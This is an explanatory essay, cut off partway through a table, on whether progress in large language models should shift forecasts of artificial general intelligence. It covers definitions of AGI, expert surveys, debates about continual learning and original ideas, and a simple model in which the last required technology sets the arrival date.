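# Does progress in large language models change long-term forecasts of artificial general intelligence?

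## The question and the argument in outline

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical artificial intelligence that would match skilled humans across most work. Researchers, companies and governments try to forecast its arrival to help them plan safety research, regulation and investment. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe how forecasts moved over five years from the middle of the century towards the near term. Over the same years, the most visible progress in AI came from large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Forecasters disagree about how much this progress should change the expected date of AGI. Some have moved their forecasts decades earlier, while others have seen the same results and hardly changed theirs.

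Reactions to a recent mathematical proof show the split. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge had found with the company's model Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, headed one section "Time to Update Your Expectations" and quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, who called this the challenge "most often named in advance as a warning sign". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, thought the proof "truly, genuinely amazing". But Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, denied that it meant AGI had arrived, because an exceptional mathematician had steered the work for months. Two months earlier, Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, had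 recalled that sceptical computer scientists used to say they would panic when AI solved the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous problems that carry a prize. Aaronson wrote that this had now happened and that people should update their expectations.

Marcus and Aaronson are answering slightly different questions, because AGI can be absent today and still be much nearer than people thought. An exchange from the year before shows the disagreement more clearly. Replying to Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), the commenter Thane Ruthenis called the rapid progress "indisputable" but was surer than ever that LLMs would not scale to AGI. One person can also alternate between the two views. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a dialogue with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski describes a median date (the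 date by which arrival is as likely as not) that swings between decades away and less than ten years away, depending on whom Demski last talked to.

### What a language model is

An LLM is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculations governed by billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the network processes an enormous amount of text, split into words or parts of words called tokens. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To write, the trained model uses its probabilities to pick the next token, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

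A pure text predictor of this sort only continues documents, but developers have since added a good deal to it. Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, lists the main steps as the transformer (the network design that LLMs share) in 2017, reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2022, and chain of thought in 2024. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made chatbots possible by training a model towards answers that people rate highly. With chain of thought, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and can use more computation on harder questions. Developers train these reasoning models partly by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, so the models learn from successful attempts as well as by imitation. An agent is a model run in a loop. The model writes a command, such as a web search or code to run, a program carries it out and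 adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The output still comes one token at a time, and in ordinary use the model's internal numbers stay fixed after training.

These additions make the phrase "LLMs will not reach AGI" ambiguous. In a comment on *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, a reader distinguished three claims it could express. The first is that today's exact recipe, made bigger, will fall short. The second is that a transformer trained to predict text will fall short, though one with other training goals might not. The third rules out transformer language models but leaves room for language models of another design. An agent trained by trial and error already goes beyond text prediction, so a sceptic who held the second view in 2023 has to say whether it covers the models of 2026. The broad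 sense of LLM, which includes reasoning models and agents, is fairer for testing the argument because it credits LLMs with everything their developers have added.

### Why a forecast is a distribution

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date AGI arrives. In *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, Zack Davis uses weather forecasts and sports bets to explain such probabilities to Metz, a journalist: if a good forecaster gives each of ten events a 70 per cent chance, about seven should happen. Davis adds that people can also reason this way about events without precedent. Not knowing when AGI will arrive is therefore no reason to treat every date as equally believable.

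The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a standing survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with top records in forecasting tournaments). In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert on the panel put an 80 per cent chance on most panellists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert put a 25 per cent chance on it happening by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Multiplying by 80 per cent gives overall chances of roughly 20, 40 and 60 per cent by those years. The overall chance of AGI therefore reaches 50 per cent only after the headline year of 2050.

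A single year can also mislead because it describes only one point in a forecast's probability distribution. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that it is debatable whether the scenario's dates represent the median or the mode (the single most likely date). When a distribution has a long tail of late dates, the mode comes well before the median. A forecaster can also raise the chance of AGI within ten years from 5 to 20 per cent without changing the median. People who disagree about whether LLMs "changed the timeline" may therefore be talking about different parts of the same distribution.

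That resolves only part of the disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a paper on the same survey, attributes roughly half of the variation in expert forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and the rest to differences between experts.

### What counts as AGI

Some of those differences come from how people define AGI. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, quotes OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". It also cites a 2023 Google DeepMind paper that describes five levels of AGI. The lowest requires only that a system match unskilled humans at non-physical tasks, and the paper already placed ChatGPT at that level.

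The definitions behind the best-known forecasts are stricter, but they differ in what they require. In 2023 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) ran an essay contest on the chance of AGI by 2043. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks" at roughly human cost or less. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers who had published at leading AI venues about two other terms: "high-level machine intelligence", which concerns tasks, and "full automation of labor", which concerns occupations.

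| Definition | Work covered | Cost | Robots required? | What must have happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy contest | Nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks | Roughly human cost or less | Yes, if physical tasks count as valuable | People can train the AI quickly and affordably |
| LEAP | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, done better than a 90th-percentile professional | Up to five times human cost | No | The system is on sale |
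| High-level machine intelligence | Every task | Cheaper than human workers | Yes | Feasibility, not adoption |
| Full automation of labor | Every occupation | Cheaper than human workers | Yes | Feasibility, not adoption |

Whether AGI requires robots and cheap computing depends on how it is defined. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) interpret the contest's wording strictly. On their reading, neither self-driving vehicles that automate every driving job nor language models that read and write as well as people would count as AGI. Their list of necessary steps includes capable robots that factories can produce cheaply, computation that costs under $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human worker, and a huge expansion of chip and power production. Part of that list follows from their own requirement that the systems be in large-scale use by the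 deadline, whereas the contest's wording refers to AI that "can" be trained. A reader who requires only feasibility could drop much of the factory building, but not the robots.

LEAP's definition drops the requirement for robots and allows a higher price. If a professional costs an employer $100 an hour, an AI replacement could cost up to $500 an hour, twenty times the ceiling that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use.

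Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, yet the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected full automation of labor about 70 years after high-level machine intelligence. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they point out that the labor question followed a series of questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and that only the question about high-level machine intelligence told respondents to assume science would continue without major disruption. The form of the answer also had an effect. Respondents who named a year for a given probability gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving within 17 years, while those who named a probability for a given year gave it an even chance within 34 years. A ten-year change in someone's forecast may therefore result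 as much from how the question was asked as from any new model.

### The argument in four premises

The case for a small update can now take a definite form.

1. AGI needs several technologies, and LLMs supply only some of them.
2. The technology that arrives last sets the date.
3. Progress in LLMs is weak evidence about how soon the others will arrive.
4. LLMs do little to bring the others closer.

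Therefore progress in LLMs should move long-term timelines only a little.

This argument is a reconstruction from claims that usually appear separately. The closest written version is probably Yarrow's *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Yarrow lists six research problems, including reliability and continual learning (lasting learning from experience after deployment), and argues that LLMs have made no progress on any of them. How far off AGI is then depends on how long each problem takes to solve. Yarrow also rejects forecasts that extend a trend without explaining it, and dismisses the idea of AI inventing AGI, arguing that humans must first build an AI that can invent. These claims roughly match all four premises, but some are stronger than the argument needs. The argument could still hold if LLMs made some progress on every problem,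 as long as one remained far from solved. Yarrow also reaches a different conclusion, that AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years and that beyond that nobody can say whether it is 30 years away or 120.

The strength of the first premise depends on the definition of AGI. It is close to trivial under the contest's wording, since a text model is not a robot, but under LEAP's it is a substantive claim about what LLMs lack for desk work. Even that claim has some support from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which uses AGI to mean the automation of most cognitive labour and identified eight limitations of current systems from expert interviews and a literature review.

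The second premise follows from what it means for a technology to be required. If *n* technologies are all necessary for AGI and arrive at dates *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, AGI cannot come before the latest of those dates. But the conclusion that LLM progress should change forecasts only slightly also depends on an assumption that is not among the four premises, that people did not expect the abilities LLMs supply to arrive last. Someone who believed in 2015 that fluent language and reasoning would take until 2080, and everything else until 2040, should now forecast AGI much earlier than they did then.

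### Evidence and cause

LLM progress can bear on the other technologies in two ways, and the third and fourth premises each deny one. It can be evidence about how hard those technologies are to develop, and it can change how fast people develop them. Suppose historians discovered that a laboratory had built a working LLM in 2005, told nobody and destroyed it. The discovery would be evidence about how hard machine intelligence is to build, though the LLM itself had sped up nothing. By contrast, an LLM that writes control software for robotics engineers may bring a good household robot closer while revealing little about how hard household robots are to build.

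One event is often both evidence about AGI and a cause of faster progress towards it. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky treats the Riemann proof as evidence, calling it a warning sign. He then makes a causal claim, that the methods behind the proof should carry over to anything people can test, including making AI better at making AI. Marcus's reply mostly concerns the causal claim. If the proof needed a brilliant mathematician at every stage, then AI of this kind assists researchers but does not yet replace them. Assistance can still speed up research, so the effect would be smaller but would not disappear. Treating LLM progress as both evidence and cause also risks double counting. If LLMs have already made robotics research faster, the recent trend in robotics includes that gain, and a forecaster who extends the trend and then adds a bonus for AI assistance has counted it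 twice.

Other people's opinions are also evidence. When asked in 2023 about GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, Byrnes said that what such models could do influenced him less than the views of reasonable friends, who had spent more time with the models and thought they were approaching a historic threshold.

Byrnes doubts that LLMs will be enough for AGI, but he does not conclude that AGI is remote. He compares LLMs with chess engines, which improve with every version and still will not take over the world. He thought this justified confidence that transformative AI (AI that would radically change the world) would not come in 2023, and probably not in 2024. But he thought ten or twenty years was ample time for researchers to invent a new technique, refine it and scale it up. Alexander makes a similar objection to inferring a distant date from the need for a new paradigm, meaning a family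 of methods with a different basic design. The inference depends, he argues, on how large a change is necessary and how often changes of that size occur. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, another forum post, argues that the missing breakthroughs "could easily take many decades". Both estimates are compatible with the view that LLMs are insufficient. They are also both compatible with the four premises, whose conclusion concerns how much a forecast changes, not the date it started from. A person who expected AGI in 2035 before LLMs existed could accept every premise and still expect it in 2035.

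## What AGI is said to need besides language models

The first premise of the argument is that AGI needs abilities that LLMs do not provide. Critics repeatedly name six: learning on the job and retaining it, learning from little data, a model of the physical world, long-range planning, reliability, and original ideas. In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, produced a similar list. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that the panel found current systems weak at long-term planning, continual learning, memory for events, causal reasoning, and dealing with the real world.

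Rising test scores do not by themselves show that these gaps are closing. In June 2026 Byrnes added a correction to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, which had said in 2023 that LLMs would "plateau", a word Byrnes now regrets. Byrnes extends the comparison with chess engines, which will never score above 50 per cent on a test made up half of chess puzzles and half of sports trivia, however strong they become at chess. Byrnes argues that LLMs may likewise keep improving at some things and always be bad at others that transformative AI requires. This claim is clearer than the old one but harder to refute, because no success at one task counts against it. To test it, critics have to name the missing ability in advance, and someone has to measure that ability directly.

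### Lasting learning after training

An LLM's weights, the adjustable numbers in its network, stay fixed after training, so a released model learns nothing from its conversations, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains. Many products let a model keep notes and read them later, but this doesn't change its weights. Human workers, by contrast, improve with experience. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel repeats Byrnes's point that skilled immigrants fit into an unfamiliar economy at once and that AGI should be able to do the same. Patel infers that firms outside software make little use of AI mainly because the models lack necessary abilities, not because adoption is slow.

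In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes gives a technical reason to think the gap is fundamental. Suppose developers train an LLM to imitate something that learns, such as a person or a program that improves at a game by trial and error. Every lesson changes the learner's weights, but the LLM's weights stay fixed once its training ends. To keep imitating the learner, the LLM would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes using only its activations, the temporary numbers it calculates while reading a text. Byrnes calls this impossible.

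In one thought experiment, an LLM is trained on text without any linear algebra and then given linear algebra textbooks in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Byrnes predicts that it could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. An LLM passes text through a fixed number of layers, each building only on earlier ones, so a single pass can perform only a limited number of steps that depend on each other. Writing out intermediate thoughts adds more passes, but each pass starts from the same weights, and Byrnes argues that the model's own notes would be as unintelligible to it as the textbook. A student who spends weeks on the same book changes as she reads, so she can understand her notes afterwards.

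A commenter called Alex disagreed, arguing that each token a model writes carries some of the result of a full pass back to the first layer. A model could therefore write an explanation of matrices that suited its own early layers, and later passes could build on it. Reinforcement learning could train it to write such explanations and to notice when one had failed. Byrnes answered that textbooks already contain good explanations, and that no text could teach such a model eigenvectors in a single pass. Alex conceded that current models would fail the test and that the method might be very inefficient. Nobody has run the experiment. The two sides disagree about how many dependent steps a new idea takes, and how far a well-chosen paragraph can reduce that number.

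Alex also argues, more importantly for forecasts, that automating AI research may not require learning this deep, because statistics, machine learning and performance engineering already have well-developed concepts that models acquire in training.

Earlier neural networks suffered from catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task destroyed their skill at old ones. The AI researcher Andrew Lampinen argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026) that scale has greatly reduced this problem. Developers now train LLMs in several very different stages, which would not work if each stage wiped out the one before. Lampinen thinks LLMs are instead weak at cumulative learning, where each thing learned makes the next easier, as knowing hundreds of mathematical concepts helps a mathematician learn another. LLMs can often pick up a task from their context, but there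 is no general method for carrying that knowledge into later work. Lampinen leaves open whether a combination of notes, retrieval and regular retraining will be enough.

Two benchmarks from 2026 are meant to measure the gap. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tests models on series of related tasks in six fields, including database queries and epidemiological forecasting. The tasks in a series share a hidden structure, such as disguised naming conventions in a database, which a system that learns could work out once and use on later tasks. Simply keeping past attempts in the context worked better than mechanisms designed for continual learning, but reliable learning from experience remained an open problem.

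*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests AI agents on 120 tasks written by more than 50 professionals. Each task consists of five assignments in one job. Later assignments draw on knowledge from earlier ones, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The model's weights stay frozen, but the agent can store memories and reusable procedures. The best of the 17 combinations of model and agent software tested was Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 5. It passed 47.7 per cent of the 600 assignments and completed 23.3 per cent of the tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt after each failure. Feedback and a second attempt raised the median combination's pass rate by only 5.3 percentage points.

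These figures do not isolate learning. An agent that learned nothing and had a constant 75 per cent chance of passing each assignment it reached would complete 0.75⁵, or 24 per cent, of the tasks and pass about 46 per cent of the assignments, almost exactly what Claude Code achieved. If later assignments are harder, a steady pass rate could also hide learning. Whatever the cause, the result does show that agents often fail somewhere in a sequence of professional work. Opus 5 was also not the newest model available. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a test of learning in unfamiliar games published in the same month, includes Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

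People at Anthropic had expected continual learning to be solved sooner. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who thought it might be "not as difficult as it seems", and the researcher Sholto Douglas, who predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The benchmarks published up to October show no sign of one. They better fit the more modest forecast in *Prosaic Continual Learning*, that longer contexts and better use of notes will make an everyday kind of learning "quite useful" over 2026 and 2027. Some models already handle notes better than others. Claude ignores an irrelevant note in its memory, while the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 always brings it up.

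An LLM's weights can also be changed without the usual slow training. In February 2026, Sakana AI presented a separate network that reads a document and immediately generates a small add-on to the LLM's weights. A commenter cited this to Byrnes as evidence that the gap was closing. Byrnes called the idea "cool" but said it was not real continual learning.

### Learning from little data

Changing the weights after release would help less if every change needed an enormous number of examples. Benson-Tilsen argues in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* that even an LLM that never stopped training would pick up new analogies and form new concepts more slowly than people do. *Large language models are general but not that general* says that a company that wants its model to do well in a niche of healthcare or finance may have to find or generate a great deal of data specific to that niche.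 Even after training on the whole public web, an LLM adapts poorly to writing styles that many human editors could manage.

Demski agrees that LLMs need far more data than humans, but doubts that their design requires this. Demski cites the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on about as much language as a person learns from. By adjusting the models' design and training on the same text more times, they matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed, since GPT-2 is far weaker than current models. Demski replied that if transformers could only memorise individual cases, they should not have reached even GPT-2's level on so little text, and that the researchers had small budgets. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example.

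BabyLM is good evidence that transformers can learn efficiently to some degree. It is much weaker evidence that they can reach the level of a 2026 model on the amount of text a person encounters, which is what Demski's argument depends on. In May 2026 Lampinen still thought that LLMs learn new fields less efficiently than one might hope, given how many related tasks they have already trained on. Of the six gaps, this one has the least public evidence of narrowing.

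### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued for years that predicting text will not lead to human-level intelligence. He wants to build AI around a world model, a component that predicts how a situation will develop and how each possible action would change it. A system with a good world model can test plans internally before it acts. LeCun favours designs that predict an abstract summary of what comes next, because most of the fine detail in a video, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree, is unpredictable and irrelevant.

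AAAI (2025) gives a related reason in a chapter on embodied AI, meaning AI that interacts with the physical world. Text leaves out the mundane knowledge that writers assume their readers share. Video shows what happens, but a system that only watches cannot learn how it should act. Passive systems typically learn correlations, while a system that acts can test its beliefs about cause and effect and revise them. The chapter adds that a body is sufficient for this kind of learning but not strictly necessary. An LLM agent that writes code, runs it and sees it crash is also learning from the results of its actions, at least during training. The criticism therefore applies more to the pure text predictors of 2022 than to the agents of 2026, although debugging code teaches a model little about how heavy objects slip or fall.

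Replacing an LLM with a world model would not automatically provide lasting learning, because a world model can also depend entirely on what it learned before release. *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026), a newsletter from New York University's Center for Data Science, reports that Wang, LeCun and two colleagues developed a special method that lets a world model adapt while it plans, for instance when the lighting changes or an object turns out to be lighter than expected.

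The gap matters less under LEAP's definition of AGI, which leaves out physical work, because an AI needs to understand the physical world only well enough to do desk jobs.

Marcus makes a similar criticism about abstract worlds such as chess. An LLM can recite the rules and still attempt an illegal move, which he takes as a sign that it keeps no dependable internal record of the board. He recommends hybrid systems that combine neural networks with symbolic software, which stores facts explicitly and applies exact rules. He also intends these systems to address LLMs' unreliability, another weakness he stresses.

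### Long-range planning and reliability

In *A Bear Case*, a set of predictions from March 2025, Thane Ruthenis traced poor planning and poor reliability to the same cause. Ruthenis thought that LLMs can solve problems whose solutions appear in their training data, and closely similar problems, but not many others. In a long project, details accumulate until the situation no longer resembles anything the model has memorised, and the model stops making reliable progress. Ruthenis's examples were software agents that broke down once a codebase became complex enough and game-playing agents that got stuck in loops and escaped only by accident.

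Both examples have dated quickly. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI project that translated Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, into another programming language in under two weeks. A commenter on *Current limitations of LLMs* watched Anthropic's Fable finish *Pokémon Red* in not much more time than an average player needs. Neither case is conclusive. The Pokémon report is one person's observation, and a translated program is unusually easy to check against the original. *From AGI to ASI* also says that current models still struggle with robust decision-making in interactive environments, though the two papers it cites for this date from 2025.

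Long plans require high reliability because the chance of a mistake grows with each step. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time, and 1,000 steps almost never. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes can do far better, so the ability to check work matters as much as the error rate.

A computer can check mathematical proofs. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge's proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. A model that often makes mistakes can still produce a correct proof if the checker rejects each mistake. This resembles the hybrid that Marcus recommends, since a neural network proposes steps and a symbolic program accepts or rejects them. But nobody has a checker of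 this kind for legal advice or a business plan. LLM-based systems have become most reliable where errors are easy to detect, and much desk work does not meet that condition.

### Original ideas and the mathematics of 2026

Benson-Tilsen's main objection is that LLMs do not originate ideas. On this view, a strong mind depends on a number of algorithmic ideas about how to learn and think. Evolution found them through an immense search, and AI researchers have few of them. Benson-Tilsen calls an idea "originary" if the thinker arrived at it independently, even if someone else had it first. A child forms the concept of a chair largely alone and attaches the word later, whereas an LLM takes the concept from human writing. That writing cannot easily teach a model to originate ideas, because authors publish the finished proof and leave out the failed attempts and abandoned hunches that led to it.

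Demski answers that LLMs no longer learn only from human writing. Demski had argued that it would be an odd coincidence if AI stopped improving right around the human level, but concedes that it would be no coincidence for a model that only imitates human text, because its ceiling is whatever humans can write in large quantities. Demski's case for further progress is that developers have since raised the ceiling twice. Training on human ratings raised it to people's ability to recognise a good answer, which can exceed their ability to write one. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, raised it again, to what people can test, which includes performance far above their own.

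If this is right, training can supply some of what Benson-Tilsen finds missing from text, because the model makes failed attempts and learns which lines of thought work. Demski expected that a model trained on ever harder theorems would eventually have to invent new abstractions as it reasoned, but Benson-Tilsen doubted it. Demski cited an experiment in which LLMs trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write out its code. Benson-Tilsen thought those models had only attached a label to concepts they already had.

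Writing in July 2025, both agreed that LLMs did badly on new problems. Demski had found them faultless as an interactive textbook on category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, but prone to basic mistakes as soon as a question went beyond the textbook. When asked to prove a new theorem, they typically gave a plausible argument with an elementary error, and the errors in newer models' proofs were just harder to spot.

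Mathematical results from 2026 have overturned that picture. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, although there is some doubt about whose ideas it contains. Alpöge guided the approach and said, in a remark Mowshowitz quotes, that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The invariant subspace problem provides clearer evidence. Roughly, the problem is whether every well-behaved linear transformation of an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of that space into itself. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, with a counterexample. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), an article in *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, reports that an internal Claude model found the argument, that Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and that a formal version passed computer checks. Genewein and colleagues list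 further results from the same year, including candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how much time certain logic problems need. Anthropic's paper on the hypothesis says that an internal model found the core algorithm with no human input.

Benson-Tilsen's definition makes these results hard to dismiss. Nobody can copy an idea that does not yet exist, and Benson-Tilsen accepts that every novel idea is also originary. A model that finds a counterexample mathematicians had failed to find for decades has therefore had at least one originary idea, so the strong claim that LLMs have none is false. They may still have such ideas less often than people do, or have only certain kinds.

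Byrnes had already made the narrower sort of claim in March 2026, writing that mathematicians seemed to agree that LLMs, despite their achievements, had not come up with useful new conceptual frames. A counterexample does not refute this, because it can settle a question within a theory that humans built, and the concepts of an operator and an invariant subspace were already in the training data. Arthur Cayley, by contrast, worked out the idea of a matrix in the nineteenth century, and other people built whole fields on it. It may take mathematicians years to find out whether the Riemann proof contains anything comparable.

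The length of that proof is also relevant to Byrnes's linear algebra experiment. Seventeen million lines are far more text than an LLM can hold in its context, so Claude presumably had to build on stored results that were no longer fully in its context, and its fixed weights did not prevent this. Byrnes could reply that the stored results combined familiar concepts, while the experiment concerns unfamiliar ones.

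*A Bear Case* predicted that much longer chains of thought would not lead to "math being solved", and Ruthenis wrote that if they did, this might invalidate the other predictions. Famous problems such as P versus NP are still open, so mathematics is not literally solved, but the results have gone far enough to call for reconsidering those predictions. One of them was that reinforcement learning would not carry over well to fields where answers are hard to check. Proofs cannot test this, because mathematics is among the easiest fields to check, but rapid progress on work that no program can grade would be evidence against it. Demski's account also puts the ceiling at what people can test.

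Benson-Tilsen argues that people who see an LLM do something impressive should conclude partly that it is more generally intelligent than they thought, and partly that the task requires less general intelligence than they thought. Benson-Tilsen believes they usually forget the second half. Demski partly agrees, having once expected fluent conversation to come with much more understanding, but warns that a critic can always pick something machines have not yet done and call it fundamental. Yudkowsky pointed out after the Riemann proof that people had named famous open problems in advance as a test. It would therefore be suspicious to decide afterwards that those problems never required much intelligence.

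None of these proofs, however, demonstrates lasting learning on the job, which critics had named in advance as a missing ability. In ordinary use, proving a theorem does not change a model's weights, so the model will be no better at mathematics next week. Lampinen notes that this need not prevent discoveries, since an LLM may reach new insights in a field even if a mathematician would learn that field more efficiently. LLMs could therefore solve problems that no human has solved and still, without lasting learning, fall short of a definition of AGI that covers nearly all desk work.

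### Repairing the design or replacing it

If LLMs do lack something, developers might add it, or they might need to build a new kind of system. Mateusz, an attendee at a live debate between Benson-Tilsen and Demski, gave a reason to expect trouble with the first approach. People who worry about AI safety often say that a developer who has fixed every known danger should still expect an unknown one. By the same logic, Mateusz argued, someone who can explain how LLMs might overcome each known weakness should expect further weaknesses that nobody has identified.

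Demski thinks the comparison fails because mistakes have different consequences. The first danger that developers miss in a superintelligent system could be fatal, but when an attempt to improve an AI fails, they can try again. They can therefore deal with weaknesses one at a time, without a complete theory of intelligence. Benson-Tilsen replied that this would produce systems that do more and more tasks but still are not creative. The mathematical results have weakened that prediction. Demski's argument is also limited to weaknesses that researchers can measure and could fix with a change within their reach, and even then they may not find that change soon.

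Fourteen people at Google DeepMind, including its co-founder Shane Legg, wrote *From AGI to ASI*. The paper reports a "relatively broad consensus" that the current paradigm is insufficient for human-level AGI, even with reasoning, retrieval and tools added. But it classifies most of the missing parts as evolutions of the paradigm rather than replacements for it, because many researchers are already working on them with the largest models. These parts include near-unlimited context, working memory, continual learning and better decisions in interactive environments.

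Genewein and colleagues use "paradigm shift" to mean a more drastic change than the evolution of current methods, such as a completely new architecture or training procedure. Their examples include chips that imitate the brain's spiking neurons, and reinforcement learning from the very start of training. They think such a shift might bring a breakthrough in learning from less data. They classify internal world models that developers add to an agent, or that emerge in training, as part of the evolution of current methods, but think explicit representations of the world might amount to a new paradigm.

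This classification reflects where researchers are working, not how hard the problems are. Neural network researchers have worked on continual learning since at least 1989, when they showed that new training could overwrite old knowledge. The classification also shows how Byrnes and the DeepMind researchers could both be right. Byrnes allows that developers might build a system that collects its experiences and retrains its own weights in a loop. The loop would then produce the lasting learning, and Byrnes's point that imitation alone cannot produce it would stand. Genewein and colleagues would call the same system an evolution of today's LLMs. Both sides accept the first premise, that today's methods lack something AGI needs, but disagree about how large a change would supply it.

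The best-known survey on the question, from AAAI's 2025 report, has the same ambiguity. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* summarises the result: 76 per cent of respondents thought that "scaling current approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. The Decoder's headline presented this as scepticism about language models, but the wording covers current AI approaches of every kind. Of the 475 participants, 67 per cent worked in academia and 19 per cent in companies, and 53 per cent came from North America. Not all of them answered every part (only 31 per cent chose to answer the questions on embodied AI, for example), so the 76 per cent may describe fewer than 475 people.

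The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, before almost all the evidence from agents and mathematics described here. The later statement by Genewein and colleagues suggests that most researchers still held the same view after that evidence appeared, though it cites no poll. Both sources concern current methods, so neither shows that researchers think AGI is far away. A researcher who expected developers to add continual learning to LLMs and reach AGI by 2030 could still have answered "very unlikely".

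## Why progress on one requirement can leave the forecast almost unchanged

If AGI needs something that LLMs lack, better LLMs alone will not produce AGI. They could still make it arrive sooner, and how much sooner depends on how the dates when each requirement is met combine to determine when AGI arrives.

### The latest date

By the second premise, AGI arrives with the last of the *n* technologies it requires:

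*T* = max(*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ)

AGI exists by a given year *t* only if all *n* technologies exist by then. If the technologies are also independent, so that news about one tells a forecaster nothing about the others, the chance of this is the product of their separate chances:

P(*T* ≤ *t*) = P(*T*₁ ≤ *t*) × P(*T*₂ ≤ *t*) × … × P(*T*ₙ ≤ *t*)

Combining the technologies into one working system takes time too, but a forecaster can count that as one more requirement.

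If artificial general intelligence requires three parts, each independently and equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 30 years, the median wait for each part is 15 years. The chance that all three have arrived after *t* years is (*t*/30)³, which is only one in eight at year 15 and reaches one half after 30 × ∛½, or 23.8 years. If a laboratory finishes one part today, the chance for the remaining two is (*t*/30)², and the median wait is still 21.2 years. Finishing one of the three parts therefore brings the median forward by only 2.6 years. With ten such parts instead of three, finishing one would bring it forward by less than three months.

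The forecast changes much more if the success is also evidence about the other parts. Suppose it showed that the remaining two will arrive within 15 years instead of 30. The median wait would then fall to 10.6 years. Completing the one part shortens the wait by 2.6 years, and the revised estimate for the other two shortens it by another 10.6. So if technologies tend to speed up together, the evidence LLMs provide about the missing parts can shorten the forecast more than the part they complete.

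The parts may also differ in difficulty. Suppose two of them will each arrive within ten years, while the third could arrive at any time in the next 60. The median wait is 30 years, because the two quick parts will be ready well before then. Finishing one of the quick parts today leaves the median unchanged, while finishing the slow part cuts it to 7.1 years. The second premise therefore supports a small update only for people who never thought language and reasoning were the slow part.

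### Ten conditions for 2043

The essay by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders is the fullest attempt to forecast AGI in this way. They estimate the chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043, meaning AI that meets the strict definition in Open Philanthropy's contest. They list ten conditions and give each a probability, assuming the conditions listed before it hold.

| Condition | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
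| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns jobs faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
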